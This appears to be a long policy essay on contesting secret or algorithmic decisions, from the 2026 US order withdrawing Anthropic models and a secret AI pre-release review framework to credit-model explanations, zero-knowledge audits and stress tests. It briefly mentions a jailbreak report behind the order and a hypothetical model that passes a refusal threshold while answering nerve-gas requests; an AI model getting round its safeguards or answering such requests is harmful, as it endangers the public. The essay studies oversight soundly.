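The Pentagon's reasons eventually became public. Much less is public about the US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026. It barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July.

According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a report from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) apparently prompted the order. Transformer found no formal test behind the order and no agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous to release. Without such a threshold, a developer cannot show that its model is safe enough to release. The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether it acted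 out of concern for safety or hostility to the company.

The legal basis was easier to dispute because the export rules are public. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog examines the theory that letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export. But the model has not yet produced the outputs in question, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access is not a release. The bureau might instead have listed the models as controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for them. Anyone could make these arguments without seeing confidential documents, but a challenger would need Amazon's report to argue that the jailbreak was harmless or that other companies' models had the same weakness.

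A company's options for appeal are limited. It can ask the Commerce Department to reconsider, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export decisions from the general statute under which courts review federal agencies. The company can still bring a constitutional claim.

Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Just Security noted that the order disclaims mandatory licensing and cites no statute that would authorise it. Developers may still find it hard to refuse, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed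 on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted customers.

The White House completed the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use them. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The public also does not know whether a developer can appeal against an unfavourable review.

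A developer's ability to contest a review depends largely on what triggers it. Tech Policy Press considers using either a published number, such as the amount of computing power used in training, or a classified assessment of what the model can do. A developer can calculate how much computing power it used and contest a mistake, but it cannot check a classified assessment. Yet the assessment would probably be a better guide to danger, since training methods that use little computing power can greatly change what a model does.

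### The European procedure

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer should see the case against it earlier. Before the European Commission fines a provider of a general-purpose AI model, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. For other measures, the Act borrows a rule from EU product law. Authorities must state the exact grounds and, unless the matter is too urgent, allow at least ten working days for a reply. If they act before hearing the provider, they must hear it as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

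This is close to what Anthropic wanted from the Pentagon, but the Commission has been able to fine these providers only since 2 August 2026, so there is little record of how it works in practice. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and information whose release could compromise an investigation or public security. A developer under investigation already knows its own secrets, so it is more likely to be denied evidence from other sources, such as a competitor's complaint or a test that officials keep secret so they can reuse it.

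### The public reading a pass

When a company releases a model after a government review, outsiders may reasonably infer that the model passed. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the review framework in August under the US Freedom of Information Act to find out what passing involves. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government claimed. Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies on 1 September.

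Two weeks later the government released 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described as revealing the framework "very partly". The group then narrowed its request to the essential documents. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government refused to produce key documents despite an agreement that it had struck with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out its reply of 30 October, in which it withheld 30 records, a total of 60 pages:

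- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privilege.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, concerns the legal authority for the framework. The government claimed privilege, which covers presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice.
- The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The government again cited national security and the 2015 law, and added commercial confidentiality.

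These details come from a Vaughn index, in which an agency describes each record it is withholding and gives its legal ground for doing so. The index lets a requester argue for disclosure without having read the records, and a judge can inspect the records in private and order their release. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's grounds by early November.

Without seeing the framework, outsiders cannot argue that its standard is too weak or that officials misapplied it. They can question the government's authority only by guessing at its legal reasoning. Even if Protect Democracy won completely, it would get the rules but not the test results for any particular model. The Freedom of Information Act also provides no way to have a model's clearance reconsidered. A reader who found a serious mistake in the documents could publish it or complain to Congress, but no official would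 have to respond.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. In most of this material, developers are judging their own work.

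The developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The description resembles an entry in a Vaughn index, but a reader who thinks a redaction is excessive has no procedure for asking a judge to look at the original. Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties for breaking these publication rules. Members of the public can report a serious safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the incident reports it receives are exempt from the state's public records law, so someone who reports an incident has no right to read the developer's account of it.

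New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, but developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of California's usual 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Outsiders will then have a verdict from someone other than the developer, but how far they can contest it will depend on how much of the auditor's evidence they can read.

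In Europe, a company that builds its product on someone else's general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. American outsiders mostly lack such a forum. But the company must set out the relevant facts and explain which rule it thinks the provider broke, so it has to find those facts before it can complain.

### Users judged by developers

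The 28 withheld messages also concern customers. The government says it derived the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which it received for national security purposes. A security firm left off the list would have to wait for a model its competitors were already using. It could not see the list or the criteria, and might not know whether to complain to the developer or the government. The secrecy may be justified as protection for the customers on the list, but it also prevents firms left off from discovering that they were excluded by mistake.

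Account suspension is a more common verdict. OpenAI's terms of use, as published in 2025, allow the company to suspend or close an account if it decides the user has broken its rules or could cause harm. A user who thinks this was a mistake can appeal through the company's support team. The terms do not entitle her to see the evidence or to have an independent decision-maker, so the company that suspended her account also decides her appeal.

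A company might suspend a toxicology student's account for misuse after she asks its chatbot dozens of questions about poisons before an exam. She is better placed than William Greene, who never saw the reports against him, because she wrote the prompts and can explain them if she kept copies. But if the company does not tell her which conversation caused the suspension, she has to defend them all, and if somebody else used her password, she may not know what she is accused of asking. She also cannot see whether a person read the conversation or software flagged it.

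A developer has a good reason not to explain in detail how it detects misuse, because a user who really was trying to poison someone could open another account and rephrase his questions. This reason is much weaker for not telling a user which conversation was at issue, since a guilty user already knows what he asked.

The constitutional rights that Greene and Anthropic invoked do not help the student, because those rights bind the government, not private companies. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to provide an appeal system, but an American user must rely mainly on her contract, which the developer wrote.

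## What would someone need to see to show that the facts are wrong?

The suspended student has to find a mistake before she can correct it, and past disputes suggest that seeing the evidence matters a great deal. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) collected 168 legal cases in which an algorithm contributed to a decision against someone, for example about a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. Of the 120 cases that had ended, challengers won 101 of the 109 in which they had obtained some evidence about the system (93%), and one of the 11 in which they had obtained none.

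The true effect is probably much smaller. Stewart coded all the cases alone and warns that cases that reach a court are not typical. The coding rules also widen the gap, because a strong claim could count as access to evidence. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded "partial access" if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50, and "no access" if their claims stayed general.

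The figures also don't show which evidence a challenger needs. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) try to identify this evidence for disputes about facts, leaving aside objections to the decider's aims.

### When a refusal is wrong

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision *normatively correct* if it achieves this aim, so the bank should approve the baker's €20,000 loan if she would repay it and refuse it otherwise. A decision can fit the bank's principle, and so be normatively correct, even if the principle is a bad one.

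The bank cannot know in advance whether she will repay. It relies on her features, which are the facts in her file, such as her income and past debts, and it accepts some risk. Suppose it approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above a threshold *τ* of 90%. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it applies this threshold to her true features *x* and the true probability *p*:

approve if *p*(*x*) > *τ*

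In practice the bank has only the features on record, *x̃*, which may contain errors, and a model's estimate of the probability, *p̂*. Its actual decision is:

approve if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*

A bank can estimate an applicant's risk correctly and still refuse someone it should have lent to. If 88 in every 100 people with the baker's features would repay, the bank's threshold still requires it to refuse all 100. The bank never discovers the 88 mistakes, because it can't observe whether someone would have repaid a loan they never received.

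Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top.

| Level | What the objector can show | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The decision is wrong about her | Evidence the model left out |
| Epistemic | Her true features do not justify the decision | Errors in her file; equally good models that disagree |
| "Somewhere contestable" | The model decides wrongly about her or about someone with a similar file | Counterfactuals or Anchors, with a sound intuition |
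| "Somewhere inaccurate" | The model's estimate is off for her or for someone similar, though every decision may be right | LIME, with a sound intuition |

### Why explanations fall short

The usual explanations of AI decisions can take her only as far as the lower two levels. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model made of a series of yes-or-no questions, on German credit records. It refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382.

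Asking for slightly more money should not turn a bad borrower into a good one. If the two requests deserve the same answer, the tree is wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be the approval at 1,382, in which case the refusal was right. The tree was also a poor model. It was correct for 68% of applicants, and since 70% of the people in the data were good risks, approving everyone would have been more accurate. The example proves that such absurd results can occur, but not that they are common in the models banks use.

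LIME, another popular method, makes many small changes to an applicant's file and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs to estimate which features push the result up or down. For this applicant, LIME also found that asking for more money helped. A model can get such a trend wrong and still make the right decisions. If it estimates a 97% chance of repayment when the true chance is 93%, the bank correctly approves the loan either way.

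Anchors, a third method, looks for conditions that are nearly always enough to produce the decision. It might find that the model refuses almost everyone who wants a long loan and has little in their current account. An applicant may reply that people with large savings deserve approval anyway. If she is right, the model is wrong about people who meet those conditions and have large savings, but she may not be one of them. If she is, her case is much stronger than the "somewhere" label suggests. She would still have to prove that large savings are enough to deserve approval, and Anchors cannot help with that.

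In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) set a lower standard. They regard a decision as contestable if the person can get evidence strong enough to trigger a review, even if it isn't strong enough to overturn the decision. By that standard the odd result at 1,382 is useful, since any sensible loan officer who saw it would look at the file again. An explanation can therefore be enough to reopen a case, though it will seldom be enough to overturn the decision, and the two papers disagree less than their definitions suggest.

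### A proof that the explanation is genuine

A bank could invent an explanation. ExpProof, a 2025 system, addresses this by letting a company prove, without revealing its model, that it computed an explanation correctly.

This helps the objector less than it seems to, because a single refusal can have many correct explanations. Suppose all of these are true of the bank's model:

- It would have approved the baker if she had asked for €16,000.
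- It would have approved her if she had been a customer for two more years.
- It would have approved her if her file had contained no unpaid phone bill.

Only the explanation about the phone bill would alert her to the false entry. The bank could give either of the other explanations instead and prove that the explanation was correct. Huang and Grote adopt the term "explanation hacking" for this kind of selection. Requiring the bank to provide every relevant explanation would soon take a lot of testing. A model might reject someone because of a combination of her sex and race, even though changing either one alone would make no difference. With ten features, the bank would have to test 1,023 combinations to rule them all out.

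Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If an explanation happened to mention the required ratio, she could calculate her own and discover the error. They propose that the bank show her the record and ask whether it is correct, which is much simpler than giving her a better explanation.

### An error in the file

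The baker's file contains another customer's unpaid phone bill. With the bill, the bank's model gives her an 84% chance of repaying, and the bank refuses her. Without it, the model gives her 92%, which is above the threshold.

Freiesleben and colleagues consider this sufficient to reverse the decision. The bank relies on its model, so it can hardly claim that the model is wrong about the corrected file. To make this argument, the baker needs to see the entry and the model's result without it, and she needs a letter from the phone company saying that the bill is not hers. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend showing people the data used about them and letting them test a limited number of alternative inputs.

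A privacy-preserving audit allows this but does not provide it. The bank's proof about its approval rates for women and men contains no information about her own file. However, if the bank commits to each applicant's record separately, it can open hers to her alone, without exposing anyone else's. It can then prove that the same secret model puts her corrected file above 90%, so she would not have to take the bank's word that a correction made no difference. But the bank has to agree to this, or a regulator has to require it.

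A developer that fails an audit may be unable to show that the facts are wrong. Suppose a safety test has 500 questions and a pass mark of 80%, and the model gets 390 right, or 78%. To overturn the result, the developer needs to find at least ten answers that the auditor wrongly marked as failures. If the audit runs in an enclave that releases only an overall score, as in Attestable Audits, the developer cannot identify any of them and so cannot contest the result this way.

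### Equally good models that disagree

Suppose that removing the phone bill raises the baker's chance only to 88%. Her file is accurate and the software followed the rules, but she still thinks the model is wrong about her. She might argue that an equally good model would have approved her.

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that the process starts from. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, measure it with a conflict ratio. If *n*₁ models would approve a person and *n*₀ would refuse her, the ratio is:

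*c* = min(*n*₁, *n*₀) / (*n*₁ + *n*₀)

The ratio is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they are evenly split. If the bank trains 200 models and 60 of them would approve the baker, her ratio is 0.3.

A few hundred models can give a reasonable estimate of the share of people who receive conflicting predictions, provided each model trains on a different sample of the data. On a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, Frohnapfel and colleagues found that 500 decision trees gave conflicting predictions for 48% of the people. A complete search found more than two million trees, which gave conflicting predictions for 52%.

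These percentages make the problem look worse than it is, because a person counts as a conflict even if only one tree disagrees. The researchers also accepted trees that scored up to five points below the best on a combined measure of accuracy and simplicity, and a bank could reasonably say that such a tree is not as good as the best one. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that multiplicity may be far less severe than worst-case estimates suggest, because its severity depends on how much the models' predictions overlap, not on how many models exist.

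Researchers also differ on what it proves when equally accurate models disagree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) suggests that a refused borrower may have grounds to question the decision if an equally accurate model would approve her. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) points out that such disagreement, called multiplicity, concerns whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it was correct.

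Freiesleben and colleagues go furthest and count multiplicity as a reason to reverse a decision. They prove that if the bank picks a model at random, the chance that the model is wrong about the baker is at least her conflict ratio, here 30%. Of the 200 models, 60 approve her and 140 refuse her, so at least 60 are wrong whichever decision is correct.

But this does not mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. The theorem applies before the bank picks a model, and the bank has already picked one that refuses her. If refusal is the correct outcome, the bank's decision is correct whatever the other models would have done. The theorem also gives the same 30% if 140 models would approve her and only 60 would refuse, although she would then have a far better case. A high conflict ratio is a good reason for a person to review the decision, as Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend. It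 supports reversal only if most of the models would approve her and the bank cannot explain why it prefers one that refuses her.

The bank could supply this evidence by committing to all 200 models and proving how many would approve the baker. At the speed Scaramuzza and colleagues measured for their smallest model, proving 200 results would take about two minutes. An ordinary audit of one model would not be enough, because it can prove only that the refusal came from the committed model, which the baker does not dispute.

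The baker would also need to know that the bank had chosen the models fairly. It could train 2,000, keep 200 that refuse her and report a conflict ratio of zero. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the models drawn at random and without regard to the person's features, but proving that they were would also require proving facts about the training. The baker cannot train the models herself because she does not have the other customers' data. She could raise this objection through an audit if the bank cooperates fully, but the secrecy prevents her from preparing it alone.

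### Evidence the model never considered

The baker has run a market stall at a profit, and the software ignored the stall's accounts. Freiesleben and colleagues call such material "overruling evidence" if considering it would change the decision. Huang and Grote describe a medical case that fits the definition. A hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient, Yaojun, is at high risk of chronic fatigue because vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the prediction may be wrong for him even if it is right for most vegans.

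How much the baker's accounts help her depends on how many good and bad borrowers could show similar ones. Of 1,000 applicants with files like hers, 880 would repay and 120 would not. Suppose that 40% of those who would repay can show accounts from a profitable business, compared with 20% of those who would not. Then 352 good borrowers and 24 bad ones have such accounts, so an applicant who has them has a 352/376, or about 94%, chance of repaying, which is enough for approval.

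She can supply the accounts but not the 40% and 20% figures. The bank may not know them either, because its model never used business accounts. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that lenders seldom have a model that includes the new evidence a person brings, and expect the two sides to negotiate.

They support the right to submit such evidence with a theorem that an ideal model makes no more wrong decisions on average when it uses more information. But this is guaranteed only for a lender that approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay. Suppose a bank requires a 90% chance of repayment, because it considers one default as bad as nine wrongful refusals. Judging by their files, 1,000 other applicants each have a 94% chance of repaying, so the bank approves them all, and about 60 default. If new evidence puts half of them at 99% and half at 89%, the bank refuses the weaker half.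 About 445 of those people would have repaid, and about 5 of the others default, so mistakes rise from 60 to 450. The bank still gains by its own standard, because it wrongly refuses only about eight people for each default it avoids. The theorem is therefore a better argument for letting refused applicants add evidence than for letting banks collect more about everybody.

The baker can still see her own accounts under a privacy-preserving audit, but to know that they might help, she needs a list of the features the model used. The bank could publish that list without revealing the model. The greater obstacle is procedural regularity, which requires each decision to match the committed rule. If a loan officer reads her accounts and approves her against that rule, the bank cannot produce a valid proof for her case. The proof would also fail if the officer had approved a friend as a favour.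 Unless the committed rule allows exceptions after a review, the bank cannot act on overruling evidence and still pass the audit, even when everyone can see the evidence.

### Do the committed data belong to the case?

A proof can be correct even when the committed data are not the true record. Bamberger and colleagues concede that the result is then legally meaningless, whether the data are wrong by mistake or because the prover cheated. This provenance gap affects every objection about facts, because the bank can give a correct proof about a file that contains someone else's phone bill.

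They suggest closing the gap with a public hash, a contract, outside auditors or a court order backed by punishment for contempt. A public hash shows that the bank has not changed the file since a certain date, but not that the phone bill in it belongs to the baker. Contracts and court orders deter a bank from lying, but this bank believes its records are accurate. An auditor could compare the file with the phone company's records, but the two may match if both companies have confused the same two customers. The baker is the person most likely to notice the error, so the simplest protection is to show her the entry before the bank commits to it.

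Bamberger and colleagues also warn that commitments make mistakes harder to correct, because they lock in errors that nobody had noticed, and that people who see less of the data are less likely to find mistakes by chance. An auditor who leafed through the bank's files might notice the same phone bill under two customers' names, but one who received only a proof about approval rates would not.

Even genuine, accurate data can give a false picture of a model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a model certified at over 99% accuracy on the audit data could score below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. A hospital that bought such a model could accept every figure in the certificate and still be badly misled. To object, it would need results from cases the audit did not use. It can collect these from its own patients once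 it has the model, but a patient or journalist who cannot run the model has only the certificate.

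## Can anyone challenge the rule itself?

The baker thinks that moving house twice in three years has no bearing on whether she will repay. If the bank's policy deducts points for it, proving that her file is accurate and that the software followed the policy only confirms the refusal. She has to argue that the policy is bad, and a privacy-preserving audit usually doesn't check whether the policy itself is sound.

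### Equal approvals, unequal mistakes

An auditor's check is also a rule, and people can disagree with it for good reasons. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 would repay, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 would. Its model predicts repayment perfectly. To keep approval rates equal, the bank approves 45 people in each group, starting with those who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
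|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 45 | 30 |
| Approved, would not repay | 0 | 15 |
| Refused, would repay | 15 | 0 |
| Refused, would not repay | 40 | 55 |

The bank approves both groups at the same rate, so it can prove that it passes any check for equal approvals. Yet it has refused 15 people in group A who would have repaid and lent to 15 in group B who will not repay. Someone who would repay has a 75% chance of getting a loan in group A and a 100% chance in group B.

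The bank could avoid every mistake by approving exactly the 90 people who would repay. Its approval rates would then be 60% and 30%, and it would fail. Approving a different number in each group doesn't help while the two numbers stay equal. If the bank approves *k* people in each, with *k* between 30 and 60, it wrongly refuses 60 − *k* in group A and wrongly approves *k* − 30 in group B:

(60 − *k*) + (*k* − 30) = 30

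The total is higher outside that range, so equal approvals result in at least 30 mistakes here. The choice of *k* only affects who bears those 30.

A defender of equal approvals might reply that the repayment figures reflect past treatment. If banks charged group B higher interest for decades, more of its members would have defaulted, and lending by repayment record would prolong the damage. A critic might answer that a loan also harms a borrower who cannot repay it, and that the 15 good borrowers refused in group A did nothing wrong. The two can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the rule. The bank could prove a second statement, about the share of good borrowers it approves, but no proof can establish which statement should decide the verdict.

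An auditor who wants a statement that a bank can prove exactly will also tend to choose approval rates, for a practical reason unrelated to fairness. A real bank can count its approvals, but it can only estimate how many good borrowers it refused.

### Secret evidence and secret law

The rules discussed so far have at least been public. A person judged on secret evidence often knows what she is accused of, even if she cannot see who said so. Under secret law, she may not know what the authority requires, even if she knows everything about her own conduct. Secret law also affects people who are not accused of anything, because nobody outside the authority can adjust to the rule or argue that it is too harsh or too lax. The White House's unpublished framework for reviewing AI models is closer to secret law than to secret evidence.

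*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) begins with Kafka's story of a people whose nobles keep the laws secret. The people are convinced that the nobles apply the laws scrupulously, but still find it an "extremely painful thing to be ruled by laws that one does not know". Goldwasser and Park propose that government agencies log their actions on a blockchain, a shared public record that nobody can quietly alter. An agency would commit to each record and prove in zero knowledge that the record obeys a rule, without revealing the record or the rule. The agency could not backdate entries. In one variant, it would pay a fee that depends on a record's contents, such as a breach of regulations, without revealing the record.

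Kafka's people would no longer have to trust the nobles' honesty, but they still would not know the laws. Suppose the secret rule is that an agency may read any email its director asks for. The agency could then give a valid proof of compliance for every email the director requested. The proofs would be worth more if a judge or a congressional committee had read and approved the rule, because the public would then know that the agency had followed a rule they approved. But only the judge or the committee could object to the rule itself.

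### Proofs about surveillance orders

The problem is less extreme when the law is public but the courts hide how they use it. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act lets American law enforcement agencies ask a judge to order a technology company to hand over a user's data. Google alone received 27,850 requests from US agencies in 2016, covering 57,392 accounts. Judges often seal these orders and forbid the company to tell the user.

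Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who ruled on such requests, complained that courts forget to unseal the orders and that almost nobody appeals them. The user doesn't know about the order, the company saves money by complying, and an agency that loses may not want to risk a precedent that makes surveillance harder. Judges therefore interpret the law with "literally no appellate guidance". Smith proposed that courts publish a cover sheet with a few facts about each sealed order.

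Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a cryptographic version of his idea:

1. When a judge signs an order, she posts a commitment to it on a public ledger, along with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The agency posts a commitment to its request for data and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over and a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
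4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open her commitment. If she refuses, the public at least knows that she refused.

Linking a request to a particular order might alert a suspect, so the agency can instead prove that the request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders. The researchers' software took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make each proof, depending on its type and size. The proofs were 287 bytes long, and checking one took at most about a third of a second.

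Courts could also publish national totals without revealing any judge's figures. Each judge would split her figure into 12 random-looking shares, one for each regional appeals court, and the courts would calculate the total by multi-party computation. Her figure would stay secret unless all 12 courts were compromised. In a simulation on a single computer, the appeals courts' part took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges. Counting the judges who had exceeded some limit, such as ten orders for Google's data, was much slower, taking tens of minutes in the larger tests.

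In 2016 the police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures to listen to a love interest's calls. A forged order would stand out in this system because no judge would have posted a commitment to it. But an agency and a company that colluded could post nothing, or post matching false entries. Frankle and colleagues rely on trial judges to check the ledger when the data are used as evidence, which would not catch surveillance that never leads to a trial.

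The proofs they tested show, for instance, that the email address in the agency's request is the one the judge approved. They do not show whether the search was lawful, whether the judge had good reason to sign, or whether the Act lets agencies obtain data too easily. The totals are more useful for challenging the Act. If a handful of judges issued most of the orders, or if most orders concerned minor crimes, critics could take the figures to Congress. That depends on courts adopting the system, and in 2018 MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* reported only that the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges.

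### Rules that programmers write

A government can also end up with secret law by accident. When a US agency makes a binding rule, it normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and answer them in the final version. Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers often make new rules without these steps when they translate a policy into code.

Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system that decided welfare claims in Colorado. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits found in neither federal nor state law. The state took about two years to correct it, even though newspapers had reported the problem. Federal law also limited food stamps for unemployed adults without children to three months, with six exceptions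 that referred to further exceptions. Citron points out that a programmer may be tempted to oversimplify such a law by coding only the limit.

Citron argues that a bug in effect becomes a new policy when it causes the same mistake in hundreds of thousands of cases. She cites a federal appeals court that treated an agency's informal guidance as a binding rule after the agency had followed it in about 292 of 300 cases.

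The public law was on the cancer patients' side, though, so they could object that the state had misapplied it without needing a new right to comment. Citron's argument is stronger where the written policy is vague and the programmer has to choose how to read it. The baker's bank disregards missed payments more than two years old, but it might count the two years from the day the payment was due or from the day it was recorded. Both readings fit the policy, and whichever the programmer picks becomes the rule for every customer.

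In Colorado, claimants could not easily tell whether the computer had used a wrong fact or a wrong rule. Texas refused a request for the data model of its benefits system, and the state's attorney general agreed that releasing it would expose confidential information about clients. Citron finds this unconvincing because the part of a program that holds the rules contains no client data. A proof of procedural regularity would not have helped the Colorado claimants, since it would have shown only that the faulty program was applied consistently.

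### When a standard becomes a number

Many laws deliberately leave room for judgement by requiring "reasonable care" or "sufficient" reserves and letting a court decide later what that meant in the circumstances. Before a zero-knowledge proof can show compliance with such a law, someone has to replace the standard with a number. Bamberger and colleagues quote Citron's remark that "software predetermines an outcome for a set of facts".

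Suppose a law requires AI developers to take reasonable care that their models do not help criminals, and a regulator checks this by requiring each model to refuse at least 950 of 1,000 harmful requests. One developer's model passes with 960 refusals, but the 40 requests it answers are all about nerve gas. Another developer's model fails because it refuses only 940, although the 60 it answers are about picking locks.

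A judge applying the standard would ask which requests each model had answered, whether the developer knew, and what it would have cost to fix. The regulator could give nerve gas more weight than locks, but then it would have to choose the weights, and its list may not include next year's worst danger. The developer of the lock-picking model could have argued to the judge that its mistakes were minor, but under the check it can only dispute the count.

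With a numerical rule, developers know in advance what they must achieve, and a regulator cannot quietly be more lenient to its friends. Bamberger and colleagues add that precision makes hidden policy choices visible and open to debate. For example, requiring banks to hold "sufficient" capital hides a disagreement that a stated percentage would reveal.

But the need for precision can change which policies officials choose. Citron reports that information technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of welfare policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. A check is also hard to change once people have committed to it. Bamberger and colleagues suggest building in alerts and occasions to reconsider it when it produces unexpected results.

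### Who sets a capability threshold?

AI companies use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, has one for chemical and biological weapons. It applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such weapons.

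Anthropic wrote this threshold itself. Its board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. The word "significantly" leaves a good deal to the company's judgement, which it had to exercise in May 2025 under an earlier version with similar wording. In a small trial of planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

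Outside experts could disagree with that approach in either direction. A virologist might say that a written plan is weak evidence of what someone could do in a lab, so the trial exaggerated the danger. Another might say that any measurable help with a weapon that could kill thousands is significant. They could also dispute what the model is compared with. If the comparison group may use rival companies' models, each new model will appear to add little, even as together they make the weapons much easier to build.

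Anyone can publish these objections, because the policy is public, and Anthropic may well listen. But nobody outside the company can require it to answer them or change the threshold. California can penalise a developer for breaking its published framework, but the developer writes the framework. If Anthropic replaced "significantly" with a number and proved that a secret model scored below it, outsiders would know more about the model but would be no better able to contest the number.

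### Publishing the check in advance

Defenders of privacy-preserving audits can answer much of this by pointing out that the check can be public even if the data and the model have to stay secret. The public can then debate the check before anyone is judged. Bamberger and colleagues illustrate this with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. In 2013 a Treasury inspector general reported that the IRS had used keywords such as "tea party" to select applications for tax-exempt status for closer review. By one count, it had singled out every conservative group and fewer than a third of the progressive ones.

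Bamberger and colleagues propose a review board that would decide in public how to certify the programs the IRS uses to choose whom to audit. The board might set criteria for keywords or have each program tested for bias on a sample of cases. Every audit would then come with a zero-knowledge proof that a certified program had selected the taxpayer, while the program and the data would stay secret.

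This would be an improvement, because citizens could argue with the board about its criteria and a taxpayer would know that no official had singled her out on a whim. Her protection would depend on how strict the certification is. If the board bans "tea party", a program can search for "patriot" instead and still pass. Running the program on sample cases could catch this, but the board would first have to define bias. It might compare how often the program selects groups on each side, or how often it selects groups on each side that have done nothing wrong. As with the two groups of borrowers, a program can pass one test and fail the other.

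Keeping the selection rule secret makes it harder to evade. If the IRS announced that it examined every claim for home-office costs above $10,000, many taxpayers would claim slightly less to avoid examination. Kroll and colleagues also accept that tax authorities may have to keep part of their selection process opaque. But a public rule against selecting people by their politics wouldn't help anyone cheat on their taxes. The board can therefore publish its limits on the program without revealing the features that make it effective. Critics can then contest those limits, but they still can't argue that a secret $10,000 threshold is unfair to people who work from home.

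### The Federal Reserve opens its models

Bank stress tests are a harder case because the secret model is itself the rule. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession and uses the results to help set how much capital they must hold. For years it kept the models secret. James McAndrews, then head of research at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said publishing the details would make the test easier to circumvent.

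Suppose a bank has $50 billion in each of two kinds of loan, and a recession would cost it 8% on both. The model wrongly predicts a loss of only 4% on one kind, so its predicted total is $6 billion. If the bank can read the model, it can move all its money into the loans whose losses the model underestimates. The predicted loss then falls to $4 billion, although the true loss is still $8 billion. Publishing the model makes this trick possible, but it also gives outside economists a chance to notice that 4% is too low, which they could hardly do while the model was secret.

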